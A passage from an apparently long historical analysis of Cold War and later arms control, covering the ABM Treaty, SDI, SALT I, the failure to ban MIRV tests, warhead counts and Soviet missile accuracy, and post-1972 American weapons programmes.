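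By the 1980s American officials disagreed about how much the Soviet Union had gained. Some in the Reagan administration said it was as much as ten years ahead in certain advanced technologies, and a 1985 Pentagon publication suggested it might be preparing a national defence. According to the FAS report, CIA officials testified that year that they did not expect it to deploy one soon. The report also cited a Pentagon survey in which the Soviet Union led in none of twenty basic military technologies. But the Soviet Union had a working production line for interceptors and could have fielded an old-fashioned system sooner than the United States.

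### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellite images showed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, so it broke the treaty's rule that early-warning radars must be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet government insisted it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 the government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

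The radar was probably meant to fill a gap in Soviet warning of missile attack, and an inland site was cheaper than one on the frozen north-eastern coast. A single radar of this kind would not have given the Soviet Union a national defence, but it gave opponents of the treaty a clear case of cheating. It also showed the limits of satellite verification, because satellites found the radar well before it could operate, yet the two governments then argued for six years about what it was.

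### Star Wars and the meaning of "development"

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and small rockets that would destroy missiles by hitting them. Many of these weapons would be based in space. The National Academies put SDI's first full budget, for 1985, at $1.74 billion, with about $24 billion expected over five years. Large sums were now going into research that the treaty permitted, but Reagan chose research to find out whether the United States should leave the treaty, not because the treaty had closed off deployment.

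The treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems soon became an obstacle for the administration, so in 1985 it announced a new "broad" reading of the treaty. This relied on Agreed Statement D, an addition to the treaty under which the parties would discuss specific limits on any future system based on "other physical principles". Under the broad reading, the ban covered only the kind of system that existed in 1972, with interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A country could therefore develop and test a laser in orbit, and would need the other country's agreement only to deploy it.

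Holmes and Weinrod (1987) made the best case for this in *Weighing the Evidence*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They asked why the negotiators would have written a separate statement about new technologies if the main text already covered them. They also pointed out that the statement mentions only deployment, while other parts of the treaty explicitly name development and testing.

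The narrow reading nevertheless fits the text better. The treaty defines a missile defence by its purpose and describes it as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars, which implies that the components might change. The article on space-based systems makes no exception for new inventions. Agreed Statement D still has an effect under this reading, because it stops a country from deploying a fixed ground-based laser that the rest of the treaty would let it test. Holmes and Weinrod also had to stretch the idea of a new physical principle to include a rocket that collides with its target, on the grounds that it used modern infrared sensors and had no nuclear warhead.

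On the narrow reading, a sensor in orbit could watch other objects in orbit but could not guide an attack on a missile in flight, and a rocket in space could not be tested against a real target. In practice the administration kept to the narrow reading and looked for work it would still permit. It argued that the ban covered "components" but not "subcomponents" or "adjuncts", so an infrared telescope on a modified Boeing 767 was acceptable as long as it could not fully replace a radar. By early 1987 the programme had thirteen projects of this sort. Like the designers of small carriers in the 1920s, the engineers were designing equipment to fall just short of a treaty definition. Congress blocked money for tests that needed the broad reading, and the Clinton administration formally dropped that reading in 1993.

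Cost damaged the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) more than the ABM Treaty did. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that SDI would probably never protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that the belief that offence was cheaper rested on old technology. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze agreed that comparative cost was the right test. He said in February 1985 that a new defence had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning cheap enough to expand that the other side would have no reason to add missiles.

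SDI never came close to passing. In Garwin's account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs eventually asked for a system that would stop some fraction of 300 warheads, out of a Soviet force of 6,000. The estimated cost was $75 billion, or at least $250 million for each warhead stopped, and the military lost interest.

### Withdrawal in 2002

The treaty stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the threat that most worried Washington changed. In January 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to let each side defend its whole territory against a small attack. The American system would have had a site in Alaska and no more than 100 interceptors. Russia preferred to keep the treaty as it was. In July 2001, under President George W. Bush, a Pentagon review found that planned tests might violate the treaty, for example by using ships' radars to track long-range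 targets.

Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He said it stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". According to the Arms Control Association, he had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments first but never did.

Russia's immediate response was mild. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could get through any new defence. On 14 June Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. It stayed in the 1991 START treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes, although the Soviet Union had warned it would leave if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Both countries kept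 cutting their deployed warheads for years.

Offensive forces grew in number after the two sides limited defence and shrank after the limit ended, the opposite of the effect described in the treaty's preamble. Relations between Washington and Moscow mattered more than missile defence did. This record doesn't refute McNamara's narrower argument, which was about a shield big enough to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The United States built only 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, enough to engage eleven warheads if commanders fired four at each. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes the system as designed only for limited attacks from countries like North Korea.

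### Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and justified them as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. They included Sarmat, a very large missile; Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at great speed inside the atmosphere; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Avangard is hard to intercept because a defender cannot calculate its path in advance, and Burevestnik and Poseidon do not follow a ballistic path.

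The 1985 report held by FAS had described this kind of response, suggesting that the Soviet Union might turn to bombers and long-range cruise missiles if defences gained the advantage over ballistic missiles. It also noted that the United States might not need to respond to slower weapons, since they posed no threat of a disarming first strike. That is probably true of Burevestnik and Poseidon, which would take hours or longer to reach their targets and are therefore better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack.

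It is unclear how many of these projects resulted from the withdrawal. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, when SDI was their main concern, and Russia had to replace its old heavy missile in any case. The end of the treaty gave these projects a public justification, and perhaps more money. Russia did not need them to overcome a shield of 44 interceptors, but its planners were building for what the United States might deploy in twenty years, with no treaty to stop it. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists, finds it paradoxical that missile defences lead other nuclear powers to enlarge and improve their forces while remaining ineffective against all but the smallest attacks.

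### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in space, and in May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion. Article I of the ABM Treaty banned such a nationwide defence, and Article V banned space-based interceptors.

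Interceptors in orbit bring back the old problem of cost. They have to hit a missile in the first few minutes of its flight, but they are always moving, and at any moment most are over the wrong part of the world. If one in a hundred is within reach of a given launch site, an attacker who adds ten missiles there forces the defender to add a thousand interceptors. Cheaper rockets and satellites help, and the cost ratio may be much better for the defender than in the 1980s, but it is still far from favourable.

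Supporters of a larger shield think the reasoning of 1972 is out of date. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) wants to drop what it calls "dated Cold War notions" that missile defences are destabilising. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three strong nuclear powers, because any two could combine to gain superiority in a first strike against the third.

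This is a serious objection, since the treaty's logic assumed two sides. But a third power can also make missile defence more destabilising. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each had 1,500 warheads, and the Americans built a shield able to blunt a joint attack by 3,000. In a war with Russia alone, that shield would face at most 1,500, and far fewer if the United States struck first. A defence that Washington considered barely adequate would look to Moscow and Beijing like preparation for an attack. The cruiser negotiations of 1927 failed over the same difficulty, because the force each navy thought it needed to be safe made the other unsafe.

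New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor agreed. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, and said that Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space particularly closely. Russia can now respond to Golden Dome by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which is much quicker and cheaper than building new ones, and could do so before the first American interceptor reaches orbit.

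## Missile launchers were frozen and warheads multiplied

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads. Limiting launchers would have been a reasonable way to limit warheads ten years earlier, when each missile carried only one. But the United States had since begun fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had about four times as many long-range nuclear warheads as in 1970.

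### What the agreement counted

According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1972), neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The two sides also could not convert launchers for light missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. Submarine launchers stayed at the number in service or under construction, but a country could add some by dismantling older launchers. The first two rows of the table come from a 1973 NATO paper held by the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the last two from the protocol, which NTI reproduces.

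| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers, after exchanges | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives the Soviet ICBM figure as 1,607, but the difference is too small to matter here.

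The Soviet Union received the higher ceilings because it had been building and the United States had not. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the number of Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, while the American total had not changed since 1967. The day before the signing, an official who dealt with Congress warned the White House that explaining the higher Soviet ceilings this way would persuade only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans. Everyone else, he warned, would ask why the country had no building programme if it needed one. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the office of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, expected critics to complain that nothing had reduced the offensive threat.

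The agreement did not limit bombers, cruise missiles, missile accuracy, the number of warheads per missile, or ICBMs on mobile launchers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) notes that the Americans wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify, but had to settle for a unilateral statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The main qualitative limit was on the size of silos, and it worked badly. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) recounts that American negotiators wanted to call any missile above 79 cubic metres heavy. The Soviet delegation refused, saying that both sides could tell a light missile from a heavy one without a definition. The Americans then announced that they would treat anything significantly larger than the Soviet SS-11 as heavy. The Soviet Union soon began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which was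 over 60 per cent larger in volume and carried six warheads but still counted as a light missile. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) dates the start of work on the SS-19 to 1970, so the Soviet government probably knew exactly how a 79-cubic-metre limit would have affected its plans.

### "Stop Where We Are"

Three years earlier, some American officials had wanted to freeze much more. In May 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would later lead the American delegation, circulated a plan called "Stop Where We Are". Both countries would freeze ICBM launchers, bombers and missile defences at their current levels. They would also stop flight-testing new kinds of missile and warhead, including MIRVs, though their laboratories could continue research.

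Officials argued over the plan on 19 June in the Review Group, a committee under Kissinger that prepared papers for the National Security Council. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day record General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objecting that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology was what arms control was all about. If an agreement left technology alone, he said, the arms race could continue and might even cost more. He also had a striking estimate. Under his plan, 79 per cent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978, and he thought the figure without any agreement would be 44 per cent. That is the difference between about 830 surviving missiles and 460. (One of Kissinger's staff pointed out that missile defences around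 the silos might raise the lower figure.)

Smith and the CIA's representative also argued that a total freeze was the easiest kind to verify. Under a partial freeze, a country has to work out whether each new missile its rival builds is a permitted kind, whereas under a total freeze any construction or testing is suspicious. Lawrence Lynn of Kissinger's staff objected that, with everything banned, any odd event in the Soviet Union might be a violation, and the United States could not react with a programme of its own without breaking the agreement too. He worried about how nervous this would make the US government, but Kieninger reports that he came to support the plan anyway.

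Smith gave his best-known warning at another meeting of the same committee, the Review Group, on 17 July 1969. When an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, he said, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and you may fool yourself into thinking you have accomplished something. Later in the meeting, Kissinger restated this argument as one side of the basic disagreement. Those on the other side, he said, stressed verification and other uncertainties. The date and meeting given here come from the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Kieninger's text dates Smith's remark to June 1969, while his footnote places it at a National Security Council meeting on 17 July.

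President Nixon would not let Smith propose the plan. On 21 July he told Smith to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of possible arrangements. When the talks opened in Helsinki that November, the American delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Nobody knows whether the Soviet government would have accepted a freeze. It was behind in MIRVs, which gave it a reason to agree, but a freeze would also have stopped it from adding about 200 ICBMs a year.

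### Why the ban had to come before the tests

A new warhead system has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and flight tests are hard to hide. Satellites and radars could detect a missile releasing several warheads on separate paths. After testing, however, a missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one, and the only sure way to count them is to open the nose. At the July meeting, officials called this the "screwdriver" approach to inspection. Smith wondered how much secret American weapons data it would expose, since the Soviet Union would also open American missiles.

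A ban on testing could therefore have prevented deployment without any inspection, as long as it came early enough. Minor cheating would not have defeated the ban. Kissinger asked in June 1969 whether one or two illegal tests would matter if a system needed 45 to develop. A country that cheated seriously would have had to run many illegal tests, all visible to others.

The opportunity to ban MIRV tests lasted about two years. The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had tested MIRVs seven times on its Minuteman ICBMs and planned 21 more tests over the next twelve months. It finished testing in the summer of 1970. From then on, a test ban would have left only the Americans with a proven weapon, so the Soviet Union had no reason to accept a ban.

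Plenty of people in Washington wanted to act in time. A State Department memorandum of March 1970, published as the National Security Archive's *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), said that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defence would serve American security best. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. In April the two delegations finally exchanged offers:

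| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each offer suited the country that made it. The American offer would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had almost finished testing, while preventing the Soviet Union from ever testing its own. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up on testing while American factories were barred from producing the weapon. A ban on all three activities was an obvious compromise, but neither government proposed it that spring.

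Kieninger believes that Nixon and Kissinger needed an offer to show Congress but designed it to fail, requiring inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse them. The evidence for this is fairly good. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which they really wanted to "hold the line". But the condition also had a practical basis. The July minutes record general agreement that the United States could not verify a ban on deployment by its own means, and the Joint Chiefs had wanted inspections since the Johnson administration. The demand made much less sense for a ban on testing. John McCloy, a veteran negotiator who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, thought that American intelligence could safely monitor a testing ban without inspectors, and so did Kissinger's own scientific advisers. McCloy wrote to Nixon in June 1970 that the government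 was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition".

By 1973 Kissinger wanted the limits on MIRVs that he had helped to prevent. The Soviet Union was about to test MIRVs on much larger missiles, and he told a colleague that even an equal number on each side "just makes it a first strike world again". *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* set out three proposals for Nixon. One would have frozen all MIRVs, leaving the Soviet Union with none and the United States with those it had already deployed. Another would have allowed equal numbers on light ICBMs only. The third would have kept MIRVs off Soviet ICBMs but let the Soviet Union keep its larger number of missiles. In May Kissinger proposed a freeze on land-based MIRVs to Brezhnev, who flatly rejected it. In August Kissinger admitted privately that the American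 position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 launchers. This ceiling was very generous, since 1,320 launchers would hold 5,280 to 10,560 warheads at four to eight per missile, roughly what the new Soviet ICBMs carried.

### Three warheads for every silo

Smith's agency worried that the Soviet Union could put enough warheads on its missiles to target every American ICBM silo. Kieninger quotes a June 1969 memorandum to Kissinger in which Lynn supposed that the Soviet Union had 400 of its large SS-9 missiles, each with eight accurate warheads. That would make 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at each of the 1,054 American silos.

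With one warhead on each missile, the same 400 missiles could attack at most 400 silos. The table compares the two cases. It assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently and that the first explosion over a silo does not destroy the warheads arriving behind it, though in practice it might.

| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos left after 400 single warheads | Silos left after three warheads on each |
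|---|---|---|
| 30% | 934 | 362 |
| 50% | 854 | 132 |
| 80% | 734 | 8 |

MIRVs can make up for poor accuracy with more warheads. Even if each warhead has a 30 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the attack in the last column destroys about two-thirds of the silos.

Multiple warheads also change who gains from going first. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, called land-based MIRVs a "good killer, but not a good survivor". In a simple example, two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile has a single warhead, a country that fires all 1,000 destroys 800 of its rival's missiles. It then has none left, while its rival has 200, so attacking leaves it the weaker side. If every missile has eight warheads, the attacker can fire only 250 missiles, aim two warheads at each silo and destroy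 960. It keeps 750 missiles with 6,000 warheads, while its rival has 40 missiles with 320. Both governments know that whichever fires first gains this advantage.

Submarines weaken this argument considerably, because an attacker has to find a missile before it can aim at it. By 1978 the United States had 5,712 warheads on submarines and 2,251 on ICBMs, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, so it would have kept most of its missile warheads even if an attack had destroyed every silo. The Soviet Union relied far more on its silos, so it probably had more reason to fear a first strike, although the American debate of the 1970s was almost entirely about the danger of a Soviet one.

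### Counting the warheads

The next table shows how fast the totals grew. The figures up to 1981 come from the Pentagon's annual reports, as compiled in a document held by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | over 4,000 |
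| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| 1990 | about 11,300 | about 12,000 |

The 1990 row is less certain. Another document held by the Federation of American Scientists gives 23,300 warheads for both countries together, and *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race* (Spring, 2000), a Heritage Foundation paper, gives about 12,000 for the Soviet Union, which leaves 11,300 for the United States. But the first document also gives the United States about 9,000 warheads in 1973, when the Pentagon reported 6,784. Its counting method is evidently broader, so the American increase after 1981 may be smaller than it looks, or may not have happened.

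Bombers cause much of the confusion. A missile carries a known number of warheads, but a bomber can carry many bombs or few, and an air force may own more bombs than its planes can carry at once. Historical Statistics gives an American total of 13,244 for 1973, nearly twice the Pentagon's figure, although its count for missiles alone is 6,254.

Sources also disagree on the figures for 1972, the year that matters most for judging the agreement. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. The Pentagon's figures for that summer are 5,700 and 2,500, and Spring puts the Soviet total at roughly 2,000.

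Soviet records help to choose between these estimates. Podvig's table lists 1,293 newer Soviet ICBMs in 1972, all with one warhead. Older types would bring that to about 1,500. The agreement counted 740 submarine launchers, including some still under construction. Even if every ICBM and submarine launcher it counted had held a missile, the Soviet missile force would have had about 2,360 warheads. Spring's 2,000 is therefore reasonable for missiles in service, as is the Pentagon's 2,500 if it includes bombers.

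Haig's 3,700 is too high for the forces of 1972. According to Kieninger, Haig was adding up what the launchers permitted by the agreement amounted to, so he may have been counting what they would soon carry. His American figure of 5,900 fits this explanation, because it lies between the number of warheads American missiles carried in 1972 (about 5,000) and in 1973 (about 6,250).

The launcher freeze itself held. American missiles carried about 2,700 warheads in 1969 and 7,000 in 1975, on practically the same number of launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs with MIRVs in 1974, and these figures, worked out from Podvig's table, show what followed:

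| | All newer Soviet ICBMs | Those with MIRVs | Warheads on those with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,166 | 10 | 80 |
| 1975 | 1,264 | 86 | 528 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 204 | 1,268 |
| 1977 | 1,416 | 332 | 2,072 |
| 1978 | 1,416 | 426 | 2,648 |

From 1976 to 1978 the number of missiles did not change, while the number of warheads on missiles with MIRVs doubled. Lynn had imagined 3,200 such warheads in a memorandum, and Smith's agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight on each SS-9 by 1978. This was a good forecast, considering that the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV.

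### What the Soviet archives showed

The forecast was much worse on missile accuracy. In the late 1970s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 missiles. At ten warheads per missile, that is two warheads for each silo. These experts expected a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, during which the Soviet Union could attack or, more plausibly, use the threat of attack to get its way elsewhere.

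Podvig tested this belief against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. The papers include Soviet flight-test results. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land.

| | American estimate (metres) | Soviet records (metres) |
|---|---|---|
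| First missiles with MIRVs, from 1974 | 470, later about 400 | 650–700 |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 | 350–430 |

The Soviet Union did build ICBMs accurate to 220 metres, but it deployed them only in 1988.

Even errors of this size greatly affect how many missiles a country can expect to have left after an attack, because a silo is a small, hard target. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and its circular error probable is *C*, its chance of destroying its target is 1 − 0.5^(*R*/*C*)². Suppose *R* is 300 metres and the attacker sends two warheads to each of 1,000 silos. About 140 silos survive if *C* is 250 metres, about 460 if it is 400 metres, and about 775 if it is 700 metres.

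American intelligence reported in 1981 that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, the year it collapsed. He concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist.

His evidence comes mainly from one collection. The flight tests also covered only about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000, but a longer flight would normally make the errors larger, which would strengthen his conclusion.

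Podvig also thinks that American analysts misread the purpose of the build-up. The Soviet military spent heavily on hardening silos, electronics that could survive radiation, and guidance systems that would still work after a nuclear attack. A country planning to strike first would need these less. The Soviet military also dropped a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in the 1990s. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

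Soviet planners had more to fear. In 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were still very weak, and Podvig estimates that only around 300 of some 1,400 ICBMs would have been available after an American first strike. American intelligence thought the number was much higher because it believed Soviet silos could withstand several times the pressure they actually could.

MIRVs were still dangerous, because they created the possibility of a disarming strike. Neither side could inspect the other's test data to find out that this possibility was still remote, and the American government believed in the threat strongly enough to buy new missiles in response. The calculations of silo losses were wrong for the Soviet missiles of 1980 but roughly accurate for those of 1990.

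### Did the ABM Treaty speed up the build-up?

Spring argues that the ABM Treaty sped up the growth in offensive weapons. In this account, Soviet leaders saw an undefended America as a chance to gain a first-strike capability. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 2,000 warheads to 12,000, and the United States had to expand its own to protect its ability to retaliate.

The order of events is evidence against this. Between December 1970 and mid-1974, the United States added 3,650 warheads and the Soviet Union added 700. American growth then slowed sharply just as Soviet growth accelerated, so if either country was following the other, the Soviet Union was following the United States.

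Both programmes also began before the treaty. President Johnson authorised American MIRVs in January 1965, partly to get through Soviet missile defences and partly because they were a cheap way to add warheads. The Soviet Union began developing its three ICBMs with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. Podvig traces them to a fierce internal debate over strategy in the late 1960s, which ended in a decision to build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Under plans from that debate, the Soviet Union would have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, a large increase but well below the 14,000 in some American projections.

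Missile defences, then, were one of the causes of MIRVs, and a world with more defences would probably have had more warheads too. American officials understood the connection at the time. In 1970 the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, remarked that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow.

Spring has a stronger case against the optimists who expected the treaty to curb offensive weapons. The American MIRV programme continued after its original justification had largely disappeared. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told the Senate that the agreements had "applied the brakes" to Soviet missile deployments. Two years later the first of four new Soviet ICBMs entered service. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* adds that Moscow had asked for a treaty on defences alone, which would have let it keep modernising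 its missiles. The Soviet government evidently did not think limiting defences obliged it to stop.

The treaty may still have made a difference at the margin. Warheads are worth more when nobody can intercept them, and money not spent on interceptors could go into missiles. But defences also give a rival a reason to add warheads, as McNamara had argued, so limiting them could have either raised or lowered the number of warheads. Podvig found that the main cause of the Soviet build-up was the momentum of the country's own arms industry. The government chose to build three different ICBMs with MIRVs largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. He judged that the cost of converting silos, rather than any treaty, was apparently the main limit on how many it deployed.

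The launcher freeze may have had more influence than the ABM Treaty, since it ruled out the most obvious way to add warheads, which was to build more silos. But there is little evidence that it pushed the competition from launchers to warheads. The number of newer Soviet ICBMs rose by only 39 between 1970 and 1972, which suggests that the Soviet wave of silo building was ending anyway, and the United States had stopped building silos in the 1960s without any agreement. Both countries had already chosen to put more warheads on each missile. Smith was right that the competition would move to whatever was left unrestricted, but most of it was already moving there. The freeze's omission of MIRVs mattered more than its limit on launchers. The negotiations were the one chance to stop MIRVs while a test ban could still have done it, and that chance had been gone for almost two years by the time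 Nixon and Brezhnev signed.

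## New American weapons after 1972 and the deliberate steering of competition

Gerard Smith warned in 1969 that a partial agreement would divert the arms race into whatever it permitted. Three years later Henry Kissinger presented this diversion to Congress as a benefit. On 15 June 1972 President Nixon spoke to members of five congressional committees about the Moscow agreements. According to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), he said he was not asking them to decide on "blind faith", and he referred their questions to Kissinger. Kieninger quotes Kissinger as answering that the Interim Agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had "a significant advantage".

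According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger also said at the same briefing that limits on missile defence would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. So he was promising Congress both less competition and competition on better terms.

Maurer thinks the second promise reflected a real policy. By 1970 the Soviet Union could match the United States in missile numbers, and Congress would not pay for many more. But American industry was well ahead in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing. A cap on numbers would hold back the Soviet Union where it was strong and stop it from answering better American weapons with more of its own. Laird, the defence secretary, told Nixon privately that the United States could make its Minuteman missiles more accurate "at a very small price", because its technology "far outstrips the Soviet Union". Cameron (2020), in *What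 History Can Teach*, gives an earlier example of this thinking. In 1963 McNamara told the Senate that the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests might increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground.

### Three rules for choosing what to limit

Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, turns this history into advice for American negotiators:

1. Do not limit a technology in which the United States has a decisive lead, such as missile defence.
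2. Seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, as in long-range nuclear forces.
3. Let a rival keep its lead in weapons that the United States does not want to build, such as shorter-range nuclear missiles, preferably in return for something.

SALT I fits these rules fairly well. The Americans left MIRVs unrestricted and conceded a higher number of launchers to the Soviet Union, since they had no plans to build more themselves. Missile defence fits less well. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American technology would eventually produce a far better shield than the Soviet Union could build, so by the first rule they should have opposed any limit. They accepted one because Congress would not pay for the shield, which left the technical lead of little use.

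Laird and Packard's support for equal limits weakened when Congress seemed to soften. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that in 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. The Pentagon then proposed putting short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected the idea because they saw no chance that the Soviet government would agree.

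It is less clear that Nixon and Kissinger had a strategy of this kind. Kissinger wrote in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", which suggests he wanted both stability and advantage. The University of Virginia Press describes the talks as a tactical part of détente, meant to give Soviet leaders a stake in peace. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 1972, the strategist William Van Cleave criticized the American approach as politically naive because it treated arms control as a cooperative exercise.

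Laird and Packard were plainly trying to steer the competition, but Nixon seems mostly to have been making the best of a weak position. "The deal is not a better deal for us than it is for them," he told his secretary of state, William Rogers, that June. He said the United States had no cards to play in offensive weapons and had given up nothing that Congress would have funded.

### Trident, the B-1 and the price of consent

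Work on two of the new weapons most closely associated with SALT I began before it. The Trident programme, for a large submarine with longer-range missiles, had begun under another name. The B-1 was a bomber meant to fly fast and low through Soviet air defences. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) puts its age at some eleven years in 1977, which dates its origins to around 1966.

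The argument for paying for the new weapons changed in 1972. On 6 June Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for the new submarine and other offensive weapons. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant* records Nixon, Rogers and Kissinger discussing how to handle this. Nixon wanted the weapons but did not want to tie them to ratification, because that might start "a hell of a fight" with senators like William Fulbright, a leading critic of the Vietnam War. Rogers also worried that Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured a strong defence, might refuse to ratify anything until he had seen the defence budget. They decided to say that the agreements and the weapons were each justified on their own merits.

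There was something close to a bargain inside the government, though no formal one with the Senate. *SALT II*, part of the Defense Department's official history, says that the Joint Chiefs' support for the talks depended on continued development of new offensive weapons. Cameron adds that the administration needed these programmes to keep its conservative supporters.

The same conversation shows how a treaty allowance can become a reason to build. The ABM Treaty let the United States put interceptors around Washington. Nixon said he had never thought the site worth building, and Kissinger said it was a major mistake to have asked for it, which they had done because Laird guaranteed in writing that Congress would pay. Yet Nixon had told congressional leaders that he certainly wanted the site, because not building what they had just negotiated would be "the wrong signal to the Russians". Congress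 did not agree, and the site was never built.

SALT I probably added little to Trident or the B-1 beyond what the United States would have built anyway, though it may have protected them from budget cuts for a few years. That protection was limited. President Carter, who had promised nothing to the generals of 1972, cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June 1977. President Reagan later revived it, and *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) reported that the first operational aircraft arrived in June 1985.

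### The cruise missile as a bargaining chip

The long-range cruise missile is more plausibly a product of SALT I. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low, under radar, and guides itself to a target. The Interim Agreement did not mention it, and within weeks of the signing, Laird asked Congress for money to develop a version for submarines. The agreement was not the only cause, however, since the air force's version grew out of an older project for an armed decoy to help bombers get past air defenses.

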